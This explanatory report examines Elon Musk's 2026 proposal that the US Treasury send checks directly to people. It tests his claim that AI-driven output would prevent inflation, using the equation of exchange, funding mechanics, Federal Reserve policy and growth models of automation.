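# Elon Musk's 2026 proposal for direct Treasury payments in an AI economy

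## What Musk proposed and what he was answering

Elon Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing humanoid robots, and SpaceX, a rocket company that now also includes his artificial intelligence (AI) business. On June 20, 2026, he wrote on X, his social media platform, that the US government should send money directly to the public. The idea of regular cash payments for everyone is much older than Musk's interest in it, and people usually disagree about who would pay. Musk avoids that question by arguing that AI and robots will produce so much that Washington can hand out money without driving up prices.

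Sputnik's *World's First Trillionaire Musk Calls on US Government to Distribute Federal Funds* (2026) printed his three-sentence post in full. He began with the policy: "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." He then answered the objection that this would cause inflation, writing that there would be none if the output of goods and services grew by more than the money supply, and that with AI and robots it would. He ended by predicting that "we will desperately be fighting deflation".

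A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Some people would favor the payments even if they raised prices somewhat. The second sentence combines a general rule about money and prices with a prediction that AI will meet the rule's condition, and the rule could be right even if the prediction is wrong. The forecast of deflation is a stronger claim still, because it requires output to grow faster than the money supply by enough to lower the overall price level.

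Life.ru's *Илон Маск предложил раздать деньги из казначейства США* (2026), a Russian news item, dates Musk's post to June 20, while the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* dates it to June 21. Time zones probably explain the difference, because the Russian item went online at 04:12 UTC on June 21, when it was still the evening of June 20 in Texas.

### The terms

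A Treasury payment is money the federal government sends directly to an individual, by check or bank transfer. The money supply is the total of cash and bank deposits available to spend, usually measured in the United States by a series called M2. Real output is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. Musk's rule compares growth in the money supply with growth in real output. It leaves out changes in velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services.

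Inflation is a rise in the general price level, and deflation is a fall in it. Disinflation is a slower rise. If prices climb 4 percent one year and 2 percent the next, inflation has halved but prices are still rising. The Miami Herald's article, from the financial site TheStreet, noted that most economists who expect AI to restrain prices mean disinflation. Cheaper robots or software would count as deflation only if the average of all prices fell. Rents or medical fees could keep rising and cancel the savings, particularly where there is a bottleneck, an input or task that nobody can expand quickly and that limits total output however cheap the rest becomes.

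Governments can fund such a program by collecting taxes, selling bonds (debt-financed payments), or creating new money (money-financed payments). Musk named none of these methods in his June post, but his defense concerns growth in the money supply, so it fits money-financed payments best.

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no work requirement. "Universal high income" is Musk's own phrase for a universal payment large enough for a high standard of living. The Washington Times (2026) described the difference as one of payment size, with much larger checks in place of a minimal safety net. Semafor focused on prices, explaining that machines would make goods so cheap that everyone could afford to live well. The two explanations imply different levels of government spending. If prices fell by half, a $1,000 check would buy what $2,000 buys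 now, but without that fall the government would have to send twice as much to provide the same standard of living. Musk has not said how much he expects to rely on larger payments and how much on lower prices.

### What Vance had said

Musk was replying to a clip of Vice President JD Vance on *The Diary of a CEO*, the podcast of the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. The word "better" in the post's opening implies a comparison with what Vance had said, which news outlets reported differently. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported that Vance had announced a White House plan to take control of every major AI company in the country. The American Bazaar described a discussion of government oversight. Digital Today, a Korean outlet relaying a report from the blockchain site Cryptopolitan, wrote that Vance had spoken of partial ownership stakes.

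The interview transcript supports Digital Today's account. The two men taped the interview on June 15, and it came out on June 18, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). Bartlett asked how Vance would redistribute the wealth that AI companies were likely to collect, and mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders, whose plan for a 50 percent public stake Cappelletti and Kim (2026) had reported for the Associated Press earlier that month. Vance answered that President Trump liked the idea too, though perhaps not the figure. When Bartlett later restated this as support for the United States "owning these big AI companies", Vance replied more narrowly that Trump liked the thought of the country "taking some stake in these AI companies" as "sort of a sovereign wealth fund idea", meaning a state-owned investment fund. Vance did not mention control, although Sputnik's version had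 some connection to the subject because a big enough shareholder can control a company. He described an inclination that Trump had already voiced in public, and he did not present a plan.

Vance then argued against the kind of policy that Musk would propose on June 20, two days after the interview came out. He was "very skeptical" that the country could let AI companies pile up trillions of dollars over ten or twenty years and then redistribute the money to workers. He thought that taxing some people to pay others had never produced a stable society and that it left the recipients subservient to the rich. He preferred what he called predistribution, in which workers get bargaining power before anyone divides the income, and he named labor unions as an important model. He did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment and thought mass inequality was the more likely problem.

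Musk's reply meets only part of Vance's objection. If the Treasury pays with new money, it doesn't need to tax anyone first, which avoids the difficulty of taking trillions back from powerful companies. Vance's worry about dependence remains, because a person who lives on a federal check relies on whoever controls it, however the government raised the money.

### How the idea developed

Musk has spoken in favor of cash payments for most of a decade, but his reasons have changed. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he said some kind of universal basic income would be necessary because there would be fewer and fewer jobs that a robot could not do better.

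In July 2020, Musk favored direct payments for reasons unrelated to robots. Congress was negotiating another round of pandemic relief, which he opposed. Republic World's *Elon Musk opposes US govt's stimulus package* (2020) collected his tweets of July 24, in which he complained that such packages were "jammed to gills with special interests earmarks", repeated that he favored UBI, and wrote that any stimulus should consist only of direct payments to consumers. He argued that giving people money lets them decide what they need, whereas legislation creates self-serving interests. Some users replied that Tesla itself had once taken $465 million in federal loans. In his June 2026 post, Musk again preferred a plain transfer to a more elaborate arrangement in Washington.

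Musk introduced the phrase "universal high income" in November 2023, after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that people would in future have a high income, not just a basic one. He expected that eventually no one would need a job, though people could have one for their own satisfaction.

A proposal for actual checks followed in February 2025, to be funded from spending cuts rather than new money. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting task force. James Fishback, who heads the investment firm Azoria, suggested paying part of the savings back to the public as a "DOGE dividend". According to Axios' *Musk says he'd look into DOGE stimulus checks*, Fishback took DOGE's target of $2 trillion in savings, set aside 20 percent, or $400 billion, and divided that among 79 million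 eligible households, for about $5,000 each. Musk replied that he "will check with the President", Fortune (2025) reported. He had called the $2 trillion a best-case outcome and thought there was a good shot at half of it, which would have reduced each check to about $2,500 under the same formula.

Trump said his administration was considering the dividend, with another 20 percent of the savings going to pay down debt. The dividend never became law. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could not verify DOGE's claimed savings for 96 percent of the grants it examined. The dividend shows that Musk was open to federal checks before 2026, but it lends little support to his 2026 argument. A dividend from spending cuts returns money the government would otherwise have spent, and it does not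 depend on AI raising output.

Musk made the monetary argument in an interview with the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath, dated November 30, 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that only AI and robotics could solve the US debt problem, and that deflation would probably follow because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He thought this could happen within about three years, or by around the end of 2028, which makes it his most testable claim on the subject.

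He repeated the case in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe. Asked why he had bothered to cut spending if technology was going to rescue the budget, Musk cited waste and fraud, and said he had hoped to buy time until AI and robots arrived. Without them, he said, the country was "1,000% going to go bankrupt". Ma (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* that deflation increases the real burden of existing debt. Musk's forecasts of falling prices and a rescued budget can both come true only if output rises by more than prices fall. If real output grew 10 percent in a year while prices fell 4 percent, the economy measured in dollars would still grow by almost 6 percent, and a fixed debt would shrink relative to it. If prices fell 12 percent instead, the dollar economy would contract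 and the same debt would grow relative to it.

By October 2026, Musk was telling the biographer Walter Isaacson that DOGE had shown that government cannot cut the deficit, according to *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026). Musk had described the cuts as a way to gain time and then concluded that they had failed, so his turn from cutting budgets to issuing checks is less abrupt than it looks.

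### The post of April 17, 2026

Musk had made both the policy proposal and the monetary argument in a post two months before he answered Vance. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses* reported that he posted it shortly after midnight on Friday, April 17, and pinned it to the top of his account. In it he called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that output would grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", so there would be no inflation. The Washington Times reported that the post drew more than 32 million views within hours.

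The replies were largely skeptical, and few of those the newspaper highlighted were about prices. The conservative commentator Justin Haskins called the proposal one of Musk's worst ideas and warned that it would expand federal power over ordinary Americans. Richard Heart, an online influencer, said a government might withhold payments for political reasons, a concern close to the dependence Vance would describe in June. Another user objected that a check cannot replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

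Writers who did address the inflation claim disagreed about it. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accepted that AI would lower prices, as any technology that raises productivity should, but still rejected the policy. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the UBI scholar Karl Widerquist called the prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

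In his April post, Musk proposed the payments as a remedy for unemployment and promised only that inflation would not occur. In June, he offered them as an alternative to public stakes in AI companies, did not mention unemployment, and predicted that prices would fall. He also made the June forecast explicitly conditional with the words "so long as", whereas in April he asserted the result without stating the condition.

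### The Economist interview

Musk gave his fullest account in a 90-minute interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, at a Tesla factory in Texas. The magazine published it on July 23, 2026. According to Kanchwala's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, Beddoes asked how societies would get through the transition without job losses, wider inequality and political instability, and suggested that governments might need higher taxes on capital or a universal basic income. Musk replied, "I think the Treasury should just simply issue people checks."

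She objected that printing money on a large scale usually causes inflation. Musk replied that inflation "is simply the ratio of money to goods and services", and that if output rose dramatically, "you can create money in the database". His definition is loose, because inflation is the rate at which prices rise, and a ratio of money to goods is more like a price level. But he evidently meant that prices rise when money grows faster than goods, and not otherwise. He then predicted that deflation would be the issue.

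Musk made the other forecast when Beddoes asked how his companies would make money and whether they would sell robots. "Money won't matter in 2036," he said, according to Cockatoo's transcript. He reasoned that people want money to buy goods and services, and that nobody would need it once machines supplied more than anyone could consume. He had told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis much the same in June, in a clip that appeared the day before SpaceX's stock market debut made Musk the first trillionaire. *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes that version, in which he gave no year.

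Checks are of little use in a world where money does not matter. The two statements are consistent if the payments are meant for the period after wages disappear and before abundance is complete, and Beddoes's question about the transition suggests that reading. But it exposes a weakness in the promise about inflation, which holds only once output is already growing faster than money. People who lose their jobs early in the transition would need the checks before then, and nothing in Musk's argument guarantees that output will rise as soon as jobs disappear.

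### His commercial interest

Musk's argument assumes the success of technology that he sells. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot, and his goal is for it to account for 80 percent of the company's value, although Rogelberg notes that its production has been delayed several times. If robots soon do most work, sales of robots will be enormous. His AI company, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI, builds systems for mental work such as programming. The Economist remarked in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that his choice to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

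Musk also has a stake in the comparison with public ownership. SpaceX is now an AI company, and he holds more than 80 percent of its voting shares. A government that took shares in the leading AI companies might well want some of SpaceX, whereas Treasury payments would leave his holdings unchanged. These interests do not make his claim about prices false. He also endorsed UBI in 2017, four years before Tesla announced its humanoid robot and six before he founded xAI, so these businesses cannot fully explain his view. They are still a good reason to look for evidence on the pace of automation from people who do not sell automation.

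### What he has not specified

Two months after the Economist interview, Barrington found that Musk had given no dollar amount, eligibility rules, funding mechanism, timetable or legislative proposal. The American Bazaar had noticed similar gaps in the June post.

Musk has described the amount only as "high" and has not said whether the Treasury would pay monthly, yearly or once. It is also unclear who would receive the payments, including whether children or foreign residents would qualify. "Universal" suggests everybody, but in April he presented the checks as an answer to unemployment, and the Washington Times took him to mean payments to Americans displaced by AI. Life.ru and Sputnik wrote of payments to citizens, though Musk had written "the people".

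He has come closest to an answer on funding. His remark about creating money in a database suggests that newly created money would fund the payments. He also told *The Economist* that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", but that is not a tax proposal because he named no rate or tax base and did not link the revenue to the checks. He speaks as if the Treasury could decide on its own to pay, and he has not described any bill for Congress to pass.

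Musk also hasn't said when the payments would start or what would trigger them, although he has dated other predictions. He expects deflation by about the end of 2028, says AI systems may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, and predicts that money will be irrelevant in 2036. Payments that began only after prices had started to fall would carry much less risk of inflation than payments that began now based on the deflation forecast, and his statements are compatible with either.

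## The inflation claim written as an equation

Musk's claim about prices is an application of the equation of exchange, which economists write as

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the money supply, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is real output. The left side is total spending on new goods and services, and the right side is the quantity bought multiplied by the average price, so both sides measure the same sum.

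M2 averaged about $22.5 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, based on monthly figures in *Money Stock Measures* from the Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank. Velocity was 1.411, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* (2026). Multiplying the two gives about $31.8 trillion, which is nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the annual value of everything the country produced at current prices. The fit is exact because statisticians calculate velocity by dividing nominal GDP by the money stock rather than observing it directly, as The FRED Blog's *The invisible pulse of the economy* explains. The equation is therefore true by definition and can't be used to predict anything without an assumption about velocity.

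For changes from one year to the next, the equation becomes

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + real output growth

This version is an approximation that works well for small percentages. The calculations below use the exact form, which is more accurate for large ones: (1 + money growth) × (1 + velocity growth) = (1 + inflation) × (1 + output growth).

If velocity stays constant, prices fall whenever output grows faster than the money supply, which is the condition Musk sets. For example, if money grows by 6 percent and output by 10 percent, prices fall by about 3.6 percent.

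Musk also wrote, after his April post, that if AI and robots raise output, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation", a remark quoted in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. The arithmetic supports part of this claim. If output rose 10 percent while money and velocity stayed the same, prices would have to fall by about 9 percent, and 10 percent more money would hold them level. But the equation has no term for who receives the money. The same increase could come from the Fed buying bonds or from banks making more loans. Sending it to households therefore needs a separate justification, such as lost wages or fairness.

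The equation omits other things that matter to a household. P is an average, so it does not show bottlenecks in particular sectors. Davis (2026), in *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'*, quotes Mariano Torres, a professor at Adelphi University, who named housing and health care as examples. Y covers only newly produced goods and services, so P does not reflect money used to bid up the prices of shares or existing houses. The equation also leaves out delays, although sending a check takes far less time than building a factory.

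### A payment of $1,000 a month

Suppose the Treasury sent $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million adult citizens. The payments would total $3.12 trillion a year. M2 stood at $23.53 trillion in October 2026. If the Fed created all of the money and nothing else changed M2, the money supply would grow by 3.12 ÷ 23.53, or 13.3 percent, in the first year. With constant velocity, real output would also have to grow by 13.3 percent to keep prices level. To keep inflation at the Fed's goal of 2 percent, output would have to grow by 11.0 percent.

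US real GDP has grown by an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). For the payments not to raise prices, output would have to grow more than four times as fast as the long-run average. If output grew at that average, prices would rise by 9.9 percent in the first year.

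A "high" income would presumably be more than $1,000 a month. The table repeats the calculation for larger checks, still with constant velocity and no other growth in money.

| Monthly payment | Cost per year | Growth in M2, and real growth needed for level prices | Inflation if output grows 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.12 trillion | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| $2,000 | $6.24 trillion | 26.5% | 22.7% |
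| $4,000 | $12.48 trillion | 53.0% | 48.4% |

These figures favor Musk in one respect, because they leave out the growth in M2 that occurs without any payments. M2 rose 5.9 percent in the year to October 2026. If that growth continued alongside the $1,000 checks, the money supply would grow by about 19 percent in a year.

A fixed payment, however, becomes a smaller share of a growing money supply. The same $3.12 trillion would add 11.7 percent to M2 in the second year and 10.5 percent in the third. After five years, M2 would be 66 percent larger than at the start, while an economy growing at its historical average would be about 16 percent larger. Prices would then be about 43 percent higher, and a $1,000 check would buy what about $700 bought when the program began. The Treasury could protect recipients by raising the payment in line with prices, but it would need more new money each year.

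The economist Milton Friedman imagined a helicopter dropping $1,000 in bills on a community, which everyone knew would never happen again. If velocity and output stay constant, a single drop raises the price level once, and inflation then stops. A monthly payment made with new money repeats the drop every month, so prices keep rising unless output keeps up.

### How the source of the funds changes the result

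All of this assumes that newly created money funds the payments. *Money-Financed Fiscal Programs* (English, Erceg and Lopez-Salido, 2017), a Federal Reserve working paper, sets out a government budget equation that also includes taxes and borrowing. The three sources of funding affect M2 differently because the Fed's definition of M2 excludes US government deposits. A dollar leaves M2 when it reaches the Treasury and re-enters when the Treasury pays it to someone.

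If taxes fund the program, each $1,000 the Treasury collects lowers the taxpayer's bank deposit and M2 by $1,000. The taxpayer's bank also loses $1,000 of reserves, the balances that banks keep at the Fed, and the Treasury's own account at the Fed gains $1,000. When the Treasury sends the $1,000 to a recipient, these steps reverse, and M2 and reserves return to their old levels. The $3.12 trillion program would then add nothing to the money supply, and with constant velocity it would need no extra output to keep prices stable. Prices would face upward pressure only if recipients spent more of the money than the taxpayers would have.

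Bonds sold to the public leave M2 unchanged in the same way. An investor pays $1,000 out of a bank deposit, and the Treasury passes it to a recipient. The investor still owns an asset worth $1,000 and has less reason than a taxpayer to cut spending, so debt-financed payments usually add more to total spending than tax-funded ones. But in Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?*, the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke noted that government borrowing normally raises interest rates, which reduces private spending and investment. Households may also save more because they expect higher taxes later, though he judged that this offsets much less than all of the added spending. M2 does rise if a commercial bank buys the bond for itself, because the bank pays from its reserves and no customer's deposit shrinks.

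Borrowing $3.12 trillion a year would add about 8 percent annually to the national debt, which the Miami Herald put at more than $38 trillion in June. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, warned that Musk's plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". His warning fits debt-financed payments best, because a government whose central bank keeps supplying dollars will not run out of them. In that case, excessive payments would cause inflation instead.

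Bernanke described two equivalent ways to fund payments with new money. The Fed can credit the Treasury's account directly, or the Treasury can issue bonds that the Fed buys and holds indefinitely, returning the interest to the Treasury. Either way, no taxpayer or investor gives up a deposit first. When the Treasury pays the recipient, the deposit is a net addition to M2, and the recipient's bank gains an equal amount of reserves. Only funding with new money produces the full 13.3 percent. Banks held about $2.97 trillion of reserves in October 2026, so a year of $1,000 payments would roughly double that amount.

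Creating money costs the government interest, because the Fed pays banks interest on their reserves. Bernanke pointed out that the rate on reserves is close to the rate on Treasury bills, so creating money saves little compared with borrowing, at least in the near term. The Fed's target range for its main short-term rate was 3.5 to 3.75 percent in July 2026. At those rates, interest on the reserves from one year of payments would cost between $109 billion and $117 billion annually, and each further year of payments would add a similar amount. Bernanke suggested recovering the interest through a permanent levy on banks.

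The 13.3 percent figure also depends on counting all of M2 as money. English and colleagues count only paper currency as money in their model, because it is the only form of central bank money that pays no interest. Americans and foreigners together held $2.49 trillion of US currency in October 2026, so one year's payments would equal about 125 percent of it. They conclude that paying for a program entirely with currency raises prices sharply, because the stock of currency is small relative to GDP. By that measure, covering the whole cost with new money that pays no interest would cause far more inflation than the M2 calculation implies.

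### Why the Treasury cannot create bank reserves

Musk told *The Economist* that "you can create money in the database", but did not say whose database. Bank reserves are entries on the Fed's ledger. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, lists $3.08 trillion of bank reserves and $807 billion in the Treasury's account as of July 1, 2026. Both are liabilities of the Fed, owed to the banks and the Treasury respectively. When the Treasury makes a payment, the Fed subtracts the amount from the Treasury's account and adds it to the account of the recipient's bank. This raises reserves but leaves the Fed's total liabilities unchanged.

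The Treasury cannot credit its own account any more than a bank customer can. It has to collect taxes, sell bonds or persuade the Fed to add the money. The $807 billion would cover about three months of the $1,000 payments if the government stopped paying for everything else. (The Treasury does mint coins, but they add to reserves only when the Fed accepts them on deposit.)

The Fed can expand its balance sheet by lending or buying assets, and it already does so on a modest scale. Taxes paid each April and June move money from bank reserves into the Treasury's account, so the Fed buys Treasury bills to keep reserves plentiful. It bought about $160 billion for this purpose in the first half of 2026, less than the $260 billion needed for one month of the proposed payments.

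The Fed cannot mail checks to households. Bernanke wrote that a central bank that gave money away on its own would almost certainly be breaking the law, and Frederic Mishkin, an economist and former Fed governor, made a similar point about the Fed in a video discussed in The Money Illusion's *Bernanke and Mishkin on helicopter drops*. Money-financed payments would need Congress to approve the spending and the Fed to provide the money.

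### Velocity does not stay still

Musk's condition follows from the equation only if velocity is constant, but velocity rose 1.5 percent, from 1.390 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.411 a year later. A similar rise during the first year of $1,000 payments would increase the output growth needed to keep prices level from 13.3 to 15.0 percent.

Money Moves Markets' *US money update* calculates that the velocity of M2+, a broad measure of money, fell by an average of 0.8 percent a year from 1960 to 2025. That decline helps Musk a little. At that pace, output would need to grow by 12.4 percent. The same analysis applied the growth equation to recent US data. With broad money growing at more than 8 percent and the economy's sustainable growth at no more than 3 percent, velocity would have to fall by at least 3 percent a year to keep inflation at 2 percent, a decline the analysis called implausible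 as a trend.

If output grew at its ordinary rate, velocity would have to fall by about 9 percent in a single year for the $1,000 payments to leave prices unchanged. It has fallen that sharply before. YCharts' *Velocity of M2 Money Stock in the US* (2026) notes that velocity tends to drop in recessions, when people save more of what they receive, and according to the market-data site Convex Trade, it fell to about 1.1 after the pandemic began. A defender of Musk's view could reasonably expect the same in an economy where workers fear for their jobs, since they might save much of the new money, which would then have little effect on prices.

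Saved money can be spent later, though. Velocity has since climbed back to 1.41, which raised total spending as much as a 28 percent increase in the money supply would have at constant velocity. If a government relied on people to save their payments, they could cause inflation by spending the money once they regained confidence.

### The payments may come before the output

The effect on prices depends on how quickly output grows. Musk has predicted that Tesla's robot could raise economic output by a factor of 10 to 100, but he gave no schedule. If output rose tenfold over ten years at a steady rate, it would grow by about 26 percent a year. Under constant velocity, payments of $1,000 a month would then cause no inflation, and prices would fall by about 10 percent in the first year.

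At $4,000 a month, however, money would grow by 53 percent in the first year, twice as fast as output, and prices would rise by 22 percent. After two years, prices would be 30 percent above their starting level, and they would not fall below it until the seventh year. By the end of the decade, M2 would be 6.3 times its original size and output ten times, so prices would be 37 percent lower than at the start. Musk would have been right about the decade as a whole, but people who lost their jobs in the early years would have lived through high inflation. This scenario is generous to Musk's claim because it assumes that the boom starts on the day of the first check.

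The Treasury could avoid the problem by waiting for each year's growth figure and then distributing only as much new money as the extra output would absorb. If the payments were the sole source of money growth, output growth of 3.1 percent would support about $234 a month for each adult, and growth of 10 percent would support about $754. This rule would fit Musk's theory better than a large fixed check, but recipients would get little until AI had transformed the economy.

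So far, AI has added to spending as well as to capacity. The Fed's July report listed the AI buildout, tariffs and energy costs among the pressures that had pushed inflation higher, according to Reuters' *Fed report cites 'stepped-up' inflation due to tariffs, Iran war, AI buildout* (2026). Prices could still fall later, since companies have to build data centers before they can sell what the centers produce. According to Econbrowser, much of the AI investment has gone to imported goods, so its net contribution to US output is smaller than the headline spending.

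### The Fed can push back in either direction

In the worked example, the money supply changes only when the Treasury sends checks. In practice, the Fed would react. Bernanke explained that most central banks set a short-term interest rate and let the money supply adjust, because interest rates have a more predictable relationship with the economy than the quantity of money does. The Fed still considers the money supply, however. *Money supply features in first Fed monetary policy report under Warsh* (Campbell, 2026) describes its inclusion in the Fed's July 2026 report, the first under the new chair, Kevin Warsh.

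If the payments pushed inflation up, the Fed could raise its rate. Loans would cost more, people and companies would borrow less, and bank deposits would grow more slowly. The Fed could also sell bonds from its own holdings and withdraw money directly. One formula that its officials consult, the Taylor rule, gives an idea of the scale:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + (long-run unemployment rate − current unemployment rate)

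The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each additional percentage point raises the prescribed rate by 1.5 points. If the $1,000 payments lifted inflation from 2 to 9.9 percent, the prescribed rate would rise by almost 12 points. The Fed does not follow any such rule mechanically, but the calculation shows that keeping prices stable could be expensive for anyone with a mortgage or a business loan. The Fed would also owe banks the higher rate on trillions of dollars of new reserves.

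The central bank's response matters more than whether the spending is labeled money-financed or debt-financed. English and colleagues simulated an increase in government purchases, which differ from cash payments. When the public believed that the central bank would create the money permanently and tolerate the resulting inflation, each dollar of spending raised output by about five dollars. When the government borrowed and the central bank kept to a fixed path for prices, the peak gain was slightly under one dollar. The larger effect came from the central bank letting inflation-adjusted interest rates fall. If the central bank paid interest on the new reserves and otherwise behaved as usual, creating money raised output no more than borrowing did.

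This finding weakens the common objection that printing money must cause inflation. The economist Scott Sumner similarly observed in The Money Illusion's *Bernanke on helicopter money* that a money drop may do little if the public expects the central bank to reverse it. But the finding gives Musk only limited support, because the Fed, not robots, would be restraining inflation. English and colleagues also warned of persistently high inflation if a central bank carried out the full program. They cited Britain in the 1960s, where expansionary policy raised output at first but left inflation that was costly to bring down.

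The Fed could also resist the falling prices that Musk predicts. He said in November 2025 that it would be impossible to expand the money supply as fast as output, yet his later remark about the database implies there is no technical limit. According to Bernanke, Friedman meant his helicopter story to show why a government never has to accept deflation. If AI pushed prices down, the Fed would cut interest rates and buy bonds until spending caught up.

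The Fed has less room to fight deflation with interest rates. If inflation went from 2 percent to minus 2 percent, the rate prescribed by the Taylor rule would fall by six points, but in July 2026 the Fed had less than four points to cut before reaching zero. Near zero, the case for using money-financed payments against deflation becomes much stronger. Bernanke proposed that Congress create a special Treasury account for such an emergency, which only the Fed's interest-rate committee could fill and only Congress could spend. The checks would then depend on a current shortage of spending instead of a forecast about AI. The Cato Institute's *Treasury's Helicopter Cop Out* argued for a simpler division of labor, in which the Treasury borrows what it needs and the Fed sticks to its own targets.

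### The money moves to people who spend more of it

Even a fully tax-funded program can raise prices if recipients spend more of each dollar than taxpayers would have. Suppose, for illustration, that taxpayers would have spent 50 cents of each dollar they lose, while recipients spend 90 cents of each dollar they gain. Moving $3.12 trillion from taxpayers to recipients would then add about $1.25 trillion to annual spending, or nearly 4 percent of GDP, with no change in M2. In the equation, velocity would rise from 1.41 to about 1.47. The effect on prices would be weaker if recipients used some of the money to pay off debts, or if idle workers and factories could meet some of the new demand.

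Widerquist, the UBI scholar who called Musk's prediction possible but wishful thinking, focused his April 2026 reply on this kind of extra spending. He supports a high universal payment and agrees that automation makes it more affordable, but he did not think a government could count on output growing faster than the money supply every year. At some point, he wrote, the government would most likely have to offset the extra spending of people who gain from the program by discouraging spending among wealthier people. He thought a well-targeted tax was the best way to do that.

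In this argument, Congress would need the tax to limit total demand even if the Fed created every dollar of the payments. The tax might have to be large. With the illustrative figures above, a recipient spends 90 cents of each new dollar and a taxpayer cuts spending by 50 cents for each dollar of tax, so offsetting a $1 payment would take $1.80 in tax. Richer taxpayers would probably pay a larger share of the tax from savings and cut their spending less.

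Strong growth in output would reduce the tax needed, and if AI performed as Musk expects, the government might not need one at all. But a tax is harder to adjust than interest rates. The Fed's rate-setting committee can change rates at any of its meetings, while Congress would have to pass a tax increase when prices were already rising.

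## What growth models say about AI and scarce goods

If payments of $1,000 a month were funded with new money and the velocity of money held steady, output would have to grow by about 13 percent in the first year to keep prices level. Economists who model automation disagree about whether AI could produce that much growth, mostly because they differ over the work and materials that AI cannot multiply. Those scarce things also affect prices, because people who have plenty of everything else will bid against one another for them.

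### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

Much of the recent work builds on a book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat total output as a combination of many tasks. People perform each task until someone automates it, after which machines can do it instead. In simplified form,

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

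Y is total output, X is the amount of each task done, and A is the general level of technology. ρ sets how easily one task can replace another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how far buyers shift toward something when its relative price falls. When ρ is below zero, σ is below one and the tasks are complements, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another, just as unlimited free bookkeeping cannot make up for a restaurant's lack of cooks.

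In an economy with two equally important tasks and σ at one-half, multiplying the amount of one task by ten raises total output by 82 percent. Multiplying it by a million only about doubles output, because the amount of the other task has not changed.

The same assumption explains Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. When food gets cheaper, people buy somewhat more of it, but their total spending on food still falls. In the model by Aghion and his coauthors, automating another task adds to the machine-made share of GDP, while falling prices for the tasks already automated reduce it. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Nearly all tasks are eventually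 automated, but the automated tasks account for only about a third of GDP, and growth settles at a steady rate.

The history of computing fits this pattern. Charles Jones, one of the three economists, points out in an essay summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration from electricity, engines or computers.

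Cost disease makes it harder to meet Musk's condition that output keep up with the money supply, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. As AI-made goods get cheaper, their share falls, and further increases in their quantity add less to real output. A 10 percent increase adds about 5 percent to real output if these goods take 50 percent of spending, but half a percent if they take 5 percent.

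### A price index with two goods

Suppose people buy only two things, one that AI makes much cheaper and one that it cannot multiply. The first falls in price by 90 percent, and the second doubles. If the first good takes 70 percent of spending at the start, the cost of the original purchases becomes

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.67

so the price index falls by 33 percent. If the first good takes only 30 percent, the cost becomes

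0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.43

and the index rises by 43 percent. The dividing line is about 53 percent. These figures assume that people keep buying the same quantities. In practice they would buy more of the cheap good, and the table also shows the cost of keeping the same standard of living when σ is one-half.

| Starting share of spending on the cheap good | Price index, same purchases | Price index, with switching |
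|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33% lower | 58% lower |
| 30% | 43% higher | 18% higher |

If the household keeps buying the same things, the cheap good's share of its budget falls from 70 percent to about 10 percent. If both price changes then happen again, its cost of living rises by 80 percent, to 21 percent above where it started. For a household that switches, the cost of living rises by only 8 percent in the second round and remains 55 percent below the start. Large early price cuts can therefore give way to inflation even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, although a household that can switch remains far better off.

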